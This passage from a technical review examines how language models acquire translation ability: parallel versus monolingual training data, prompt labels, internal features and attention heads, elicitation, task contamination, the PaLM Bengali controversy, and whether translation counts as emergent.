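To find out when this mechanism formed, Körner and colleagues replaced the middle six layers of the finished model with those of earlier versions, keeping the bottom ten and top eight. With middle layers from the version trained on 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the finished model's accuracy. With those from the 25-billion-token version, it reached 98%. The earlier versions translated less well on their own, so their middle layers had largely formed before the rest of the model could make full use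 of them.

The combined model had 18 layers from the end of training, and the early version had nothing equivalent, so the result doesn't show that the early version could already translate and only needed a better prompt. The bottom layers seem to have mattered most. Adding the finished bottom layers to an early version always improved its translations to some extent, whereas adding only the finished middle layers did not. Earlier tests had linked the bottom layers to copying, so a tendency to copy may have partly held the early model back.

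The study shows how translation develops but not whether it can develop without translations, because the corpus still contained the matching sentences described earlier. Word counts explained little of the variation in when the model learned each word, but over a third of the variation they did explain came from how often a word appeared near its translation. The model's middle layers may have developed from monolingual text, scattered translations or both.

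### The interlingua hypothesis

Translation researchers call a language-neutral code between the source and target languages an interlingua. Brinton and colleagues propose that language models use something similar. In their account, the first half of the network's layers converts a sentence into abstract features, and the second half turns those features into text in the language the prompt requires. Translation would then depend on the model's ability to read the source language and write the target language well, and would need little machinery specific to the pair.

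If this is right, a model's skill in each language should predict how well it translates between them. Brinton and colleagues tested this on 18 languages with a linear regression:

BLEU(S→T) ≈ β₀ + β₁ × skill(S) + β₂ × skill(T)

S is the source language and T is the target. The measure of skill was accuracy on GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that exists in many languages. The equation explained 74% of the variation in scores for Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and 51% for Aya, a multilingual model of the same size. Adding a term for the product of the two skills made almost no difference. Other measures of skill explained less of the variation, with 24% to 29% for accuracy on a grammar test and 5% or less for perplexity.

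The product term isn't a very demanding check because it depends only on the two skill scores, so it could not detect that a model was unusually good at a particular pair, such as Spanish and Portuguese. A more convincing analysis in the paper gives each language one score as a source and one as a target. The sum of the two scores explains 93% of the variation for Llama and 88% for Aya, which leaves little variation that could be specific to a language pair.

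Even so, these results don't show that the models learned from monolingual text. Languages with more monolingual text also tend to have more translations, as in PaLM's corpus, so a model that had learned entirely from translations could be good at both GlobalMMLU and translation in French, and bad at both in a rarer language.

Brinton and colleagues also looked inside the models for the parts that do the translating. They examined attention heads, the small units in each layer that perform attention. For a human translation r, they calculated

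M = log p(r | correct source) − log p(r | unrelated source)

and estimated how much each head contributed to M. Using an unrelated source sentence as the comparison avoids the main weakness of Fu and colleagues' perplexity test. They repeated this for all 56 directions between eight languages, and mostly the same heads mattered in every direction. Nine of Llama's ten most important heads ranked among the top 30 in all 56.

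To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers replaced the output of the ten most helpful heads with its average value. This lowered BLEU scores about twice as much as doing the same to ten random heads in the same layers. It also hurt performance on GlobalMMLU more than the random replacement did, which suggests that the heads do more than translate. The damage to grammar, compared with the random replacement, was slightly larger for Llama and smaller for Aya.

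This is fairly good evidence that trained models use the same mechanisms for many language pairs. It is weaker evidence about where those mechanisms came from, because a model that learned from translations in dozens of languages would also benefit from reusing them.

### Why Xhosa and Southeast Asian languages give different answers

The interlingua hypothesis also predicts that training a model on more monolingual text in a language can improve its translation of that language. Brinton and colleagues tested this with Xhosa, a South African language in which both of their models were only moderately proficient. They trained each model further on 100 million tokens of either Xhosa–English translation pairs or monolingual text. The monolingual mix was 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German, to preserve the model's ability in those three languages. The table gives BLEU scores for Llama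 and a 3-billion-parameter version of Aya. The last column is the gain from monolingual text as a share of the gain from parallel text.

| | Before | Monolingual text | Parallel text | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Xhosa→English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 99% |
| Aya, Xhosa→English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 | 73% |
| Llama, English→Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 | 38% |
| Aya, English→Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 116% |

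For translation into English, monolingual text was almost as good as parallel text for Llama and only somewhat worse for Aya. The scores for translation into Xhosa are too low to mean much, but they show that the 99% figure doesn't hold in general.

The comparison may also overstate the advantage of monolingual text. Much of the parallel text was English, so the models trained on it saw less Xhosa. Their training data also had no French or German to help maintain their ability in those languages. Llama's score from French into English fell from 43.3 to 38.9 after parallel training, but only to 42.3 after monolingual training. This general damage may have offset some of the benefit of the translations. Training on Thai translations even made Llama worse at translating into Thai, which suggests that the parallel training was far from ideal.

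*OpenSeal* suggests the opposite. The paper trained a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model trained on English, on 34.7 billion more tokens to add ten languages, mostly from Southeast Asia. The large drop reported earlier comes from an experiment that replaced the translations with unrelated text but kept the format, so a labelled English sentence still came next to an unrelated passage in another language. This may have taught the model to ignore the source sentence, as in Qorib and colleagues' experiment with shuffled translations. A model trained on ordinary monolingual text is a fairer comparison.

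| | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel text | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary monolingual text | 24.2 | 30.2 |
| Unrelated text in the parallel format | 22.0 | 23.2 |

The model trained on ordinary monolingual text reached nearly four-fifths of the score of the model trained on parallel text in both directions. About half of the apparent 15-point loss in translation into English therefore seems to come from the misleading format, or from other differences in the training mix, rather than from the lack of translations. The remaining gap of seven or eight points is substantial, and the model trained on parallel text was ahead in all ten languages in both directions.

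The remaining disagreement most likely comes from the models' different starting points. Llama and Aya were already multilingual and could translate some Xhosa, so they may only have needed to connect more Xhosa words to representations they already had. OLMo 2 had learned mainly English and had to build most of these connections from scratch, a task for which translations should help most. If so, Brinton and colleagues can be right about models that are already trained, since they make no claim about what pretraining requires.

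Scale may matter too. In a smaller OpenSeal experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter model and 10 billion tokens, training on monolingual text produced only 52% of the score achieved with parallel text when translating from English, and 55% when translating into English. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 79%. Translations also had a smaller effect in the larger model trained on PaLM's corpus, but in OpenSeal both the model and the amount of training text grew, so either could be responsible.

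### Learning a language from a grammar book

A model can also learn about a language from its prompt, without further training. Brinton and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Tanzer and colleagues, who gave language models a grammar book for a language the models had not encountered. The book included example sentences with translations. Using the book, the models could translate to some extent.

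Aycock and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the improvement came from the book's translated examples, not its explanations. The improvement is therefore weaker support for the rival account than it first seemed. On that account, a model that already has language-neutral representations might need only a description of how a new language expresses them.

The finding shows that a few translations are more useful to a model than a description of the grammar. The models did not have a large amount of monolingual text, so we can't conclude that translations are more useful than that. Unsupervised translation works because millions of sentences reveal how a language's words are used, and a grammar book has far too few sentences.

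### Local and global learning

One working hypothesis combines the two accounts by distinguishing local from global learning. In local learning, a model uses bilingual signals within a single training example, such as an English sentence followed by its Chinese translation. In global learning, it connects passages with similar content from different parts of the corpus. The model may also store what it learns in different ways.

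This fits much of the evidence. Global learning could explain why Shao and colleagues' models roughly matched sentences across languages, while local learning may be needed to match words precisely. Global learning could also explain how Huang and colleagues' model learned from translations on separate pages.

Global learning covers two different cases. A model might connect an English page with its French translation elsewhere on the web, or it might connect two pages written independently about the same subject. Only the second case would show that a model can learn to translate without any translated text. Testing this would require the stricter ablation suggested earlier, which removes translated pages, and enough training for the model to produce real translations.

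## Having the ability and showing it

Researchers use a model's output to judge what it has learned, but a model can fail to translate for different reasons. Suppose a user asks for "The students should receive a grant immediately" in German and gets the English sentence back. The model may have learned no German, or it may have learned plenty but continued the prompt in a way the user didn't want.

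An ability is absent if nothing the model has learned would let it do the task. It is untriggered if the model could do the task but the prompt doesn't lead it to try. It is weak if the model tries and does badly. One of the models that Shao and colleagues trained without bilingual documents turned the sentence about the grant into "Die Studierenden sollten eine Unterstützung erhalten" ("The students should receive support"). The model tried to translate the sentence, but it left out "immediately" and replaced "grant" with the vaguer "support".

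These cases are easier to tell apart in translation than in most tasks, because a program can check which language a text is in without judging whether the translation is correct. Roughly, the average score S splits into

S = r × q + (1 − r) × w

where r is the share of outputs in the requested language, q is the average score of those outputs, and w is the average score of the others. If a new prompt raises r and leaves q unchanged, the old prompt was failing to trigger an ability that the model had. If r is close to 1 and q is low, the ability is weak. If no prompt produces a translation at all, either the ability is absent or nobody has found the trigger.

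### Labels from PaLM's own training text

Briakou and colleagues used the translations in PaLM's corpus to find better prompts. They looked at what came directly before the sentences in each translation pair and collected the most frequent labels that consisted of an unbroken string of characters followed by a colon. They sorted these by hand into four types. One type, the name of the language in English, was the default that most researchers already used.

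They then tested each type on the full PaLM model by asking it to translate 1,012 Wikipedia sentences into each of the 44 languages. The prompt consisted of a label for English, the sentence, and a label for the other language. The table gives the average results when the prompt contained no examples.

| Type | Label for French | Times found, all languages | chrF | Output in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
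| Default | French: | 1,464 | 31.1 | 69.1% |
| Language code | FR: | 568 | 11.2 | 18.8% |
| Native name | Français: | 981 | 45.0 | 97.2% |
| "Translation" | Traduction: | 1,305 | 41.6 | 83.5% |

Replacing each language's English name with its native name, such as "French" with "Français", raised the average score by 14 points. Using language codes raised the score from 52.8 to 56.7 for the four high-resource languages, but lowered it from 28.3 to 2.7 for the 29 low-resource languages, whose translation pairs contained no such codes.

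With five examples in the prompt, the choice between the default and native labels no longer mattered. Both scored 50.3, and 99.9% of the output was in the right language. The new labels didn't help with translation into English either, where the default scored 33.0 BLEU and the other three scored about 31.

### Why one word made such a difference

Most of the improvement came from writing in the right language more often. This is clearest for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, because an English output shares almost no characters with, say, an Arabic reference translation and scores close to zero. If the score for outputs in the wrong language (w) is zero, dividing the overall score by the share of outputs in the right language estimates the score for those outputs (q).

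| | Default: chrF | Right language | Estimated q | Native: chrF | Right language | Estimated q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 20.0 | 39.4% | 50.8 | 50.9 | 98.8% | 51.5 |
| Russian | 32.4 | 58.1% | 55.8 | 55.3 | 99.8% | 55.4 |
| Persian | 24.7 | 51.2% | 48.2 | 47.5 | 98.3% | 48.3 |
| Thai | 34.8 | 81.1% | 42.9 | 48.7 | 99.9% | 48.7 |

When PaLM wrote Arabic, Russian or Persian, it translated about equally well with either label. For Thai, the native label seems to have improved the translations too.

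The same division for all 44 languages gives 45.0 for the default label and 46.3 for the native one, so the choice of language would explain about nine-tenths of the gain. That share is probably too high, because w isn't always zero. For French, the default label gives an estimate of 73.0, higher than PaLM's actual score with five examples. Some outputs in the wrong language must therefore have earned points, as English text would for names and shared words. If such outputs scored 10 on average, the choice of language would still explain about three-fifths of the gain.

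A label could work even if it was rare in PaLM's training data. The search found native names for only 16 of the 44 languages, and Arabic and Serbian, which gained the most from them, were not among the 16. A simpler explanation is that a word in Arabic makes Arabic text more likely to follow. The English word "Arabic" is a weaker cue, since English text usually follows it. This also explains why translation into English didn't improve, since 99.4% of those outputs were already in English.

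The label "Превод" supports this explanation. It means "translation" in Serbian, Bulgarian and Macedonian, so it narrows the choice to a few languages but doesn't identify which one. With labels of this type, PaLM wrote in the right language 58% of the time for Bulgarian, 30% for Macedonian and only 2% for Serbian.

Serbian also shows that checking the output language isn't always enough. With the default label, about half of the outputs were in Serbian, but the score was only 3.3. Serbian has two alphabets, and the reference translations are in Cyrillic, so PaLM was probably writing Serbian in Latin letters. The native label raised the score to 55.3.

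Only Indonesian did much worse with the native label. Its score fell from 58.9 to 27.3, and the share of outputs in Indonesian fell from 81% to 27%. If the label was "Indonesia", it may have been a poor cue because the country has the same name in English.

Examples in the prompt do more than indicate the output language. Moving from the native label to five examples raised the average score by another 5.3 points, even though the output was already in the right language 97% of the time with the native label. For translation into English, five examples added 4 points, with almost no change in how often the output was in the right language.

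The examples may have shown PaLM what a finished answer should look like. In *Yes-MT's Submission to the Low-Resource Indic Language Translation Shared Task* (2025), language models asked to translate Indian languages added phrases such as "The translation of the given sentence is" and an analysis to 66% of their outputs when given no examples, and to 0.18% when given ten. This extra text lowers the score even when the translation is good.

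### How prompts and scores can mislead

An ineffective prompt can also hide the effect of training data. When Briakou and colleagues removed translated text from the 1B model's training data, its zero-shot score for translating into the four high-resource languages rose slightly, from 15.7 to 16.4 chrF, whereas the five-example test described earlier showed a loss of 39%. Without examples, neither model translated much, so removing the translated text could do little to lower the score.

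Later models still sometimes answer in the wrong language. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) tested instructions containing mistakes and found that, for every model and language pair, heavily garbled instructions made the model less likely to write in the requested language. The study also warns that COMET doesn't penalise output in the wrong language, so it may give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian.

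Some researchers discard outputs in the wrong language before they score the rest. This measures how good the translations are when the model uses the right language, but hides how often it does so. In *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025), a translation model called LlaMAX failed to put 99.89% of English sentences into Turkish. A user would regard this as a total failure, but it is little evidence of how well LlaMAX can write Turkish, because a fault in the prompt or the software could have produced the same result.

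### Missing German and poor German

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a better prompt would not have been enough. Their prompts already contained five examples, which was enough for PaLM to write in the right language almost every time. But the model trained without bilingual documents wrote in German only 44% of the time, about half as often as the model trained on everything, and otherwise mostly wrote in English.

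Restoring the parallel documents brought the share back above 85%, while restoring the code-switching documents left it at around 45%, even though those documents switch languages often. To translate on request, a model has to change language at the right point and keep the meaning, and code-switching text gives it little practice in doing both.

The score fell from 16.2 BLEU to 5.0. If the only problem had been the choice of language, it should have fallen by only about half, to 8.2. The larger drop fits the earlier finding that the German was worse too. BLEU doesn't average as neatly as this calculation assumes, but the gap between 8.2 and 5.0 is large.

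The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what better prompting could achieve. If every output had been in German, with no change in quality, the model trained without bilingual documents would have scored about 11.5 and the model trained on everything about 18.7. The weaker model would have gained more, but most of the gap would have remained.

Shao and colleagues also read 100 of the weaker model's German outputs, which usually preserved who did what but often lost when, why or to what degree. In one case, the model translated the statement that a decision had been deliberate but dropped the explanation that diversity was an important topic there. These errors came from weak translation ability, which may also explain the model's English outputs. When a model gives no German word a high probability, it may give a higher one to the English words, which it can copy from the prompt.

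A weak ability can also be visible inside a model. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examined what models would have answered at intermediate layers. For well-supported languages such as Spanish, the middle layers often contained the correct answer in some other language, and later layers translated it into the requested one. For Marathi and other poorly supported languages, this intermediate answer also disappeared in the later layers, but no correct answer replaced it. The model had computed the meaning but could not express it in the requested language, so a clearer request for Marathi would not help.

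### Internal features that start a translation

If some failures are due to a missing trigger, researchers might be able to find that trigger inside the model and activate it directly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Finding the Translation Switch*, using a 2-billion-parameter, instruction-trained version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal state into simpler parts. At each layer, Gemma's state h is a list of 2,304 numbers. The autoencoder converts it into a list a of 16,384 features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

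a = JumpReLU(Eh + b), and h ≈ Da + c

E, D, b and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a task.

The search had three stages:

- **Frequency.** Wu and colleagues gave Gemma 98 English sentences to translate into Chinese. They kept features that were active in at least 60% of the prompts at the end of the source sentence, at the name of the target language or at the end of the prompt. This left 1,004 features.
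- **Influence.** For each feature, they raised its value and recorded how the rebuilt state changed. The change is a vector, which shows the direction in which the feature pushes the model.
- **Consistency.** They kept features whose vectors pointed in almost the same direction as those of the rest of their group. This left 45.

The consistency filter is less informative than Wu and colleagues suggest. They present it as a check that a feature has a stable effect across sentences. But the step from a to h is linear, so raising one feature always pushes the rebuilt state in the same direction, whatever the sentence. The filter can only find features that resemble one another. To test whether these features cause translation, researchers have to change them and see what happens.

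Wu and colleagues switched features off by multiplying them by zero and amplified them by doubling them. They measured COMET scores and the share of outputs that another language model judged to have failed as translations. Failures included text in the wrong language, untranslated text and off-topic replies. Switching off the most consistent features in layer 25 raised the failure rate by 48 percentage points and lowered COMET by 8.5 points, while switching off the least consistent ones had little effect.

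The table shows what happened when they amplified a single feature in layer 12.

| English into | COMET, normal | COMET, amplified | Failures, normal | Failures, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 73.6 | 78.0 | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Japanese | 44.8 | 47.6 | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Russian | 54.4 | 55.6 | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Arabic | 40.5 | 42.0 | 42.5% | 29.5% |

Failures fell by between 31% and 46%, even though three of the four languages weren't used in the search. Doubling one number can't teach a model Japanese, so Gemma must already have been able to translate some of the sentences it had failed on. Without the change, Gemma sometimes replied to a sentence as if it were a message, expanded on its topic or continued it in English instead of translating it.

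The amplified feature also made Gemma more likely to begin with a label such as "Translation:" or "Arabic:". For Arabic, the share of outputs with such a label rose from 46% to 77%. These labels resemble those that Briakou and colleagues found in PaLM's corpus, so amplifying the feature may work partly by making the model write itself a better prompt.

The COMET scores improved much less than the failure rates. Some of the new translations were probably poor, which would mean the ability was weak as well as untriggered. COMET may also have scored some of the earlier wrong-language outputs too high.

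Wu and colleagues call the ability innate, but their model had already gone through instruction training, which may have created or strengthened these features. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the model learned from incidental translations during pretraining. All the tests involved translation, so the features might also help the model follow other kinds of instructions.

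Wu and colleagues trained Gemma further on 20,000 good translations, choosing sentences for which the features were least active. The failure rate fell to 0.9%, compared with 3.6% after training on 20,000 random pairs. The small model's features were also useful for choosing training data for a larger Gemma model, but not for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A smaller Llama did benefit from data chosen with its own features, so this result doesn't mean that Llama models lack such features.

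### Separate parts for language and meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for the attention heads that matter for translating between English and ten other languages. They studied base models, which have had no instruction training, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They started with prompts containing five translated examples and no instructions. They then replaced the translations either with correct ones in a mixture of other languages, which removed the information about the target language, or with random sentences in the right language, which removed the link in meaning with the source sentences.

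They then measured how far each head could repair the damage:

Δ = log p(y | spoiled prompt, head restored) − log p(y | spoiled prompt)

Here y is the correct next token, and "restored" means the head's output is replaced by its average output on the unspoiled prompts. A large Δ means the head carries the missing information.

Fewer than 1% of heads had a large effect, and they were mostly the same for all 20 directions. The heads that carried the target language were mostly different from those that carried the meaning. Among the top 5% of heads for each, fewer than a quarter were in both groups. The division between r and q in the outputs therefore roughly matches a division between heads in these models.

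The researchers also gave the models a sentence with no examples, instructions or mention of a language. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group made the models translate about as well as an explicit request did. When the language heads were switched off, the models stopped producing the target language.

The added outputs came from prompts with translated examples, so they carried information about the task and the language. But they were averages over many prompts and contained nothing specific to the sentence being translated, so the model had to supply the translation itself.

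### What a success or a failure proves

Each of these methods is a form of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show an ability it has. The best score that researchers obtain is a lower bound. If P is the set of prompts they have tried and s(p) is the score with prompt p, then

highest s(p) in P ≤ highest s(p) over all possible prompts

PaLM's score of 31.1 correctly measured how well it did with one label, but its scores of 45.0 and 50.3 showed that it could do better. Nobody knows whether it could score higher than 50.3.

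A successful translation proves that the model has the ability, provided that the method used to elicit the translation didn't teach the model to translate. A native label contains almost no information about how to translate, and five sentence pairs are far too few to teach a model Arabic. The results of further training are harder to interpret. After Gemma was trained on 20,000 random sentence pairs, its COMET score for Chinese rose from 73.6 to 82.5, well above the 78.0 it reached with the amplified feature. The training may have drawn out more of an existing ability or taught the model some Chinese.

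A model that fails to translate may lack the ability, or the prompts may have failed to elicit it. Either explanation fits the model that Qorib and colleagues trained to translate from English into Indonesian, which could barely translate in reverse, even with five examples. Looking inside a model doesn't always settle the question, because parts of the mechanism can form before the model can use them, as Körner and colleagues found with middle layers.

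Failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the same method works on a comparable model. PaLM's 1B version scored 0.1 BLEU when translating from Gujarati with five examples, while the full model scored 37.5 with the same kind of prompt. Since the prompt worked for the full model, the small model probably couldn't read Gujarati. But small models may also be worse at picking up a task from examples, so the 1B model may still have had some ability that the prompt didn't bring out.

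## Untrained, untargeted and unpredicted abilities

People often call translation an "emergent" ability of language models. The label can stand for four different claims:

- The training data contained no examples of the task.
- The developers did not aim for the ability.
- Nobody predicted it.
- It appeared suddenly as models got larger.

An ability can be untrained, untargeted or unpredicted without being the other two. The early unsupervised translation systems learned without human translations, even though translation was their developers' only goal. PaLM's developers did not aim for translation, but its corpus contained millions of translation pairs.

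### The Bengali broadcast

According to BuzzFeed News, the presenter Scott Pelley said in a *60 Minutes* interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, broadcast on 16 April 2023, that some AI systems are "teaching themselves skills that they aren't expected to have". His example was a Google program that had "adapted on its own" to questions in Bengali, a language he said its training had not covered. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that with very little prompting the program could now translate "all of Bengali".

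The program was PaLM. Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that PaLM's paper lists Bengali in the training data. BuzzFeed News reports that the paper puts Bengali's share at 0.026%, or about 200 million of PaLM's 780 billion tokens. Mitchell said that prompting a model in Bengali draws out Bengali it has already learned. According to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, she also suspected that Google did not understand how its model worked and had an incentive not to.

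A Google spokesperson answered that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, but Google had not trained it to translate or to answer questions. This is the second claim on the list, and nothing in the evidence contradicts it. Viewers had heard an extreme form of the first claim, that the model had learned a language without training on any text in that language.

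Pichai had made a narrower version of the first claim a year earlier, at Google's annual developer conference, when he said that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". In May 2023, a month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues reported 43,046 Bengali–English translation pairs across 16,138 instances in PaLM's corpus. The label "Bengali:", which researchers use in translation prompts, appeared twice before these pairs. Some of the pairs are probably false matches, and nobody checked the Bengali ones by hand, but Pichai's statement is true only if every pair is a false match.

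Manyika's remark about prompting is better supported. When PaLM translated from English into Bengali with no examples in the prompt, 66.5% of its output was in Bengali, and five examples raised that to 100%. Translating from Bengali into English, it scored 30.8 BLEU without examples and 35.4 with five. These scores are good, but the test covered only 1,012 Wikipedia sentences, far less than the "all of Bengali" that Manyika claimed. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, called his claim "unscoped" and asked how anyone had tested it.

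### Circassian, Kalamang and task contamination

A similar story spread in March 2024, soon after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. An Qu, who had been building software for Circassian, a language of the Caucasus with little text online, gave Claude a prompt containing about 5,700 Circassian words and sentences with their translations. Claude translated new text well, and Qu reported that it had learned the language from the list. Qu withdrew this conclusion after finding that Claude could translate Circassian without the list.

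To show that the list taught Claude the language, Qu would have needed to try several different prompts without the list and show that Claude could not translate with any of them. Knowing what was in the training data would also have helped, but Anthropic had not published it.

Claude 3 Opus was unusually good at translating languages with little text. *From LLM to NMT* (Enis and Hopkins, 2024) found that it translated better than other language models, but also found signs that its training data included FLORES-200, the public test set used in the study. Enis and Hopkins then wrote new tests to rule this out, and Claude still did well at translating languages with little text into English.

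Enis and Hopkins found test contamination, where the training data contains the test questions themselves. Li and Flanigan described a broader problem they called "task contamination", where the training data contains other examples of the same task. They found that language models did better on datasets released before the models' training data was gathered than on datasets released afterward. On classification tasks too new to be in the training data, the models rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer.

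Task contamination matters because researchers often call a test zero-shot when the prompt contains no examples, and readers may take this to mean that the model has never seen any. Briakou and colleagues conclude that none of their 44 languages is truly zero-shot for translation. Li and Flanigan's comparison of dates would not help detect contamination in translation, because people were publishing translations long before anyone collected training data.

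The alternative is to find a language that the model has never seen. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, people speak more than 7,000 languages, and researchers have found web text in about 1,500 of them. Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book for one of the others, Kalamang, and tested them on translation. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and no close relatives among widely spoken languages, and it is essentially absent from pretraining corpora. Garrett Tanzer took the test himself after studying the book for more than ten hours, and he beat every model in the first round. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later translated into Kalamang much better than the earlier models.

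Even when translating Kalamang, the models had examples. The prompt contained Kalamang sentences with their translations, and the models had seen plenty of translation between other languages. Whether the training data contained examples of the task depends on how broadly we define the task. PaLM's training data contained examples of translation, including Bengali translation, but probably not most of the sentences in its test.

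### Whether translation appears suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues gave the fourth claim its best-known definition, calling an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was arithmetic, which the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do.

By the first part of this definition, translation was emergent for some languages but not others. Translating from Bengali with five examples in the prompt, the 1B model trained on PaLM's corpus scored 0.3 BLEU, the 8B model 5.8 and PaLM 35.4. For French, the scores were 18.0, 37.0 and 47.2. The models and test sentences were the same for both languages, so whether an ability counts as emergent can depend on how narrowly it is defined and on which model sizes researchers train.

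Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the models. Suppose a model gets each word of a translation right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets a run of n words right with probability pⁿ. BLEU averages runs of one to four words geometrically, so leaving out the length penalty,

BLEU ≈ 100 × (p × p² × p³ × p⁴)^(1/4) = 100 × p^2.5

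A stricter test might count only perfect sentences. For a sentence of 20 words, the score would be 100 × p²⁰.

| Words right | BLEU | Perfect 20-word sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 41 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 77 | 12% |
| 98% | 95 | 67% |

If larger models steadily get more words right, their BLEU scores rise steadily too, because BLEU gives partial credit. The share of perfectly translated sentences, a stricter measure, stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests had been scored with similarly strict measures. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its improvement looked much smoother. Partial credit may also explain why GPT-3's BLEU scores for translation rose smoothly over all eight model sizes.

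The argument shows that scoring can create jumps, but not that it creates all of them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps in a continuous measure, the probability a model gives to the right answer. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random starting values. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers.

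Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs at every size. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed close to zero and then jumped between one saved version and the next.

The researchers traced the jump to attention. The relevant attention heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt before the jump, then focused on the few tokens that mattered. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it, the earlier version recovered most of the difference. They also trained small models on an artificial task in which each answer depended on three of 16 digits. The models normally learned in sudden steps, but they learned smoothly and almost immediately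 when the researchers nudged attention towards the right digits.

This is good evidence that some abilities appear suddenly during training. It is not conclusive, because a probability that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand still looks like zero on a graph with a linear scale. The models were also small, and none of the tests involved translation.

The random timing could also make an ability seem to jump with model size. Researchers usually train one model of each size. If the 1B run happens to learn an ability late and the 8B run early, the ability will seem to need 8 billion parameters. With ten runs of each size, they might find that the chance of learning it rises gradually with size.

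An average score can also rise smoothly when the learning is sudden. Baherwani and colleagues studied single prompts because performance jumped at slightly different times even on similar prompts. A translation test covers thousands of words and phrases, and if the model learns each one suddenly but at a different time, the average score will rise smoothly. So we can't tell from GPT-3's smooth curves whether it learned individual words gradually.

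### Which languages a model would translate

Whether anyone could have predicted translation depends on what they were trying to predict: which abilities a model would have, how strong they would be, or when they would appear. GPT-2's ability to translate French surprised its developers, but an auditor who searched the training corpus beforehand might have made a better prediction.

Suppose an auditor has the counts that Briakou and colleagues published for PaLM's corpus but can't test any models. The auditor would naturally predict that PaLM can translate, and that it does best with French, German and Spanish, which have the most translation pairs. Ranking languages by monolingual text would give the same top three, since the two counts rise together. The table compares the number of pairs with BLEU scores for translation into English, with five examples in the prompt.

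| | Translation pairs | Rank among 44 | 1B | 8B | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 6,618,381 | 1 | 18.0 | 37.0 | 47.2 |
| Spanish | 5,717,352 | 3 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 32.9 |
| Portuguese | 1,048,717 | 6 | 21.1 | 38.0 | 50.9 |
| Chinese | 706,948 | 8 | 5.5 | 16.2 | 31.3 |
| Korean | 518,738 | 10 | 0.7 | 10.5 | 31.7 |
| Bengali | 43,046 | 22 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 35.4 |
| Macedonian | 38,521 | 24 | 3.2 | 26.1 | 45.9 |

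The forecast would have been useful but rough. Seven of the ten languages with the most pairs were among the 8B model's ten best. The auditor would have wrongly included Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and missed Macedonian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian. Macedonian ranked seventh, well ahead of Chinese, which had 18 times as many pairs.

Macedonian probably benefited from being close to Bulgarian and Serbian, and more distantly related to Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian. Together, the six languages had about 2.5 million pairs. Portuguese, which did better than French at all three model sizes, is similarly close to Spanish. An auditor who knew some linguistics could have allowed for this, though not perfectly. Belarusian has the same relatives as Macedonian and nearly as many pairs, but it scored only 12.0 with the 8B model and came last of all 44 languages with PaLM.

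The counts also predicted the larger model's scores less well. The rank correlation between the number of pairs and the score, calculated from the published tables, was 0.77 for the 1B model and 0.43 for PaLM. The 1B model had learned little beyond the most common languages, so the number of pairs largely determined how its scores ranked. PaLM could translate all 44 languages, and other differences mattered more. Gujarati had the fewest pairs of any language, 5,333, yet PaLM scored 37.5 on it and only 32.9 on Spanish.

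Some of those differences may come from the test, and counting text in the corpus would not reveal this. The test sentences were originally English, and human translators translated them into the other languages. If the Spanish translations were freer than the others, a good translation back into English would match the original less closely and score lower.

### How well it would translate

An auditor would have had more trouble predicting how well the models would translate. The 1B and 8B models trained on the same examples, so any forecast based only on the data would be the same for both. With five examples in the prompt, the 1B model averaged 5.7 and the 8B model 21.4 when translating into English from the 11 medium-resource languages. Briakou and colleagues also trained conventional French-to-English systems on only the mined pairs, and the best of these scored 38.4 on the same test.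 As a forecast of the language models' French-to-English scores, that would have been almost right for the 8B model, more than double the 1B model's score and nearly nine points too low for PaLM.

Training small models first is a more promising method. If s₁ and s₈ are the scores of the 1B and 8B models, and each multiplication of size by eight adds the same number of points, the forecast for PaLM's 540 billion parameters is

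s₅₄₀ = s₈ + (s₈ − s₁) × log(540/8) / log(8) ≈ s₈ + 2.03 × (s₈ − s₁)

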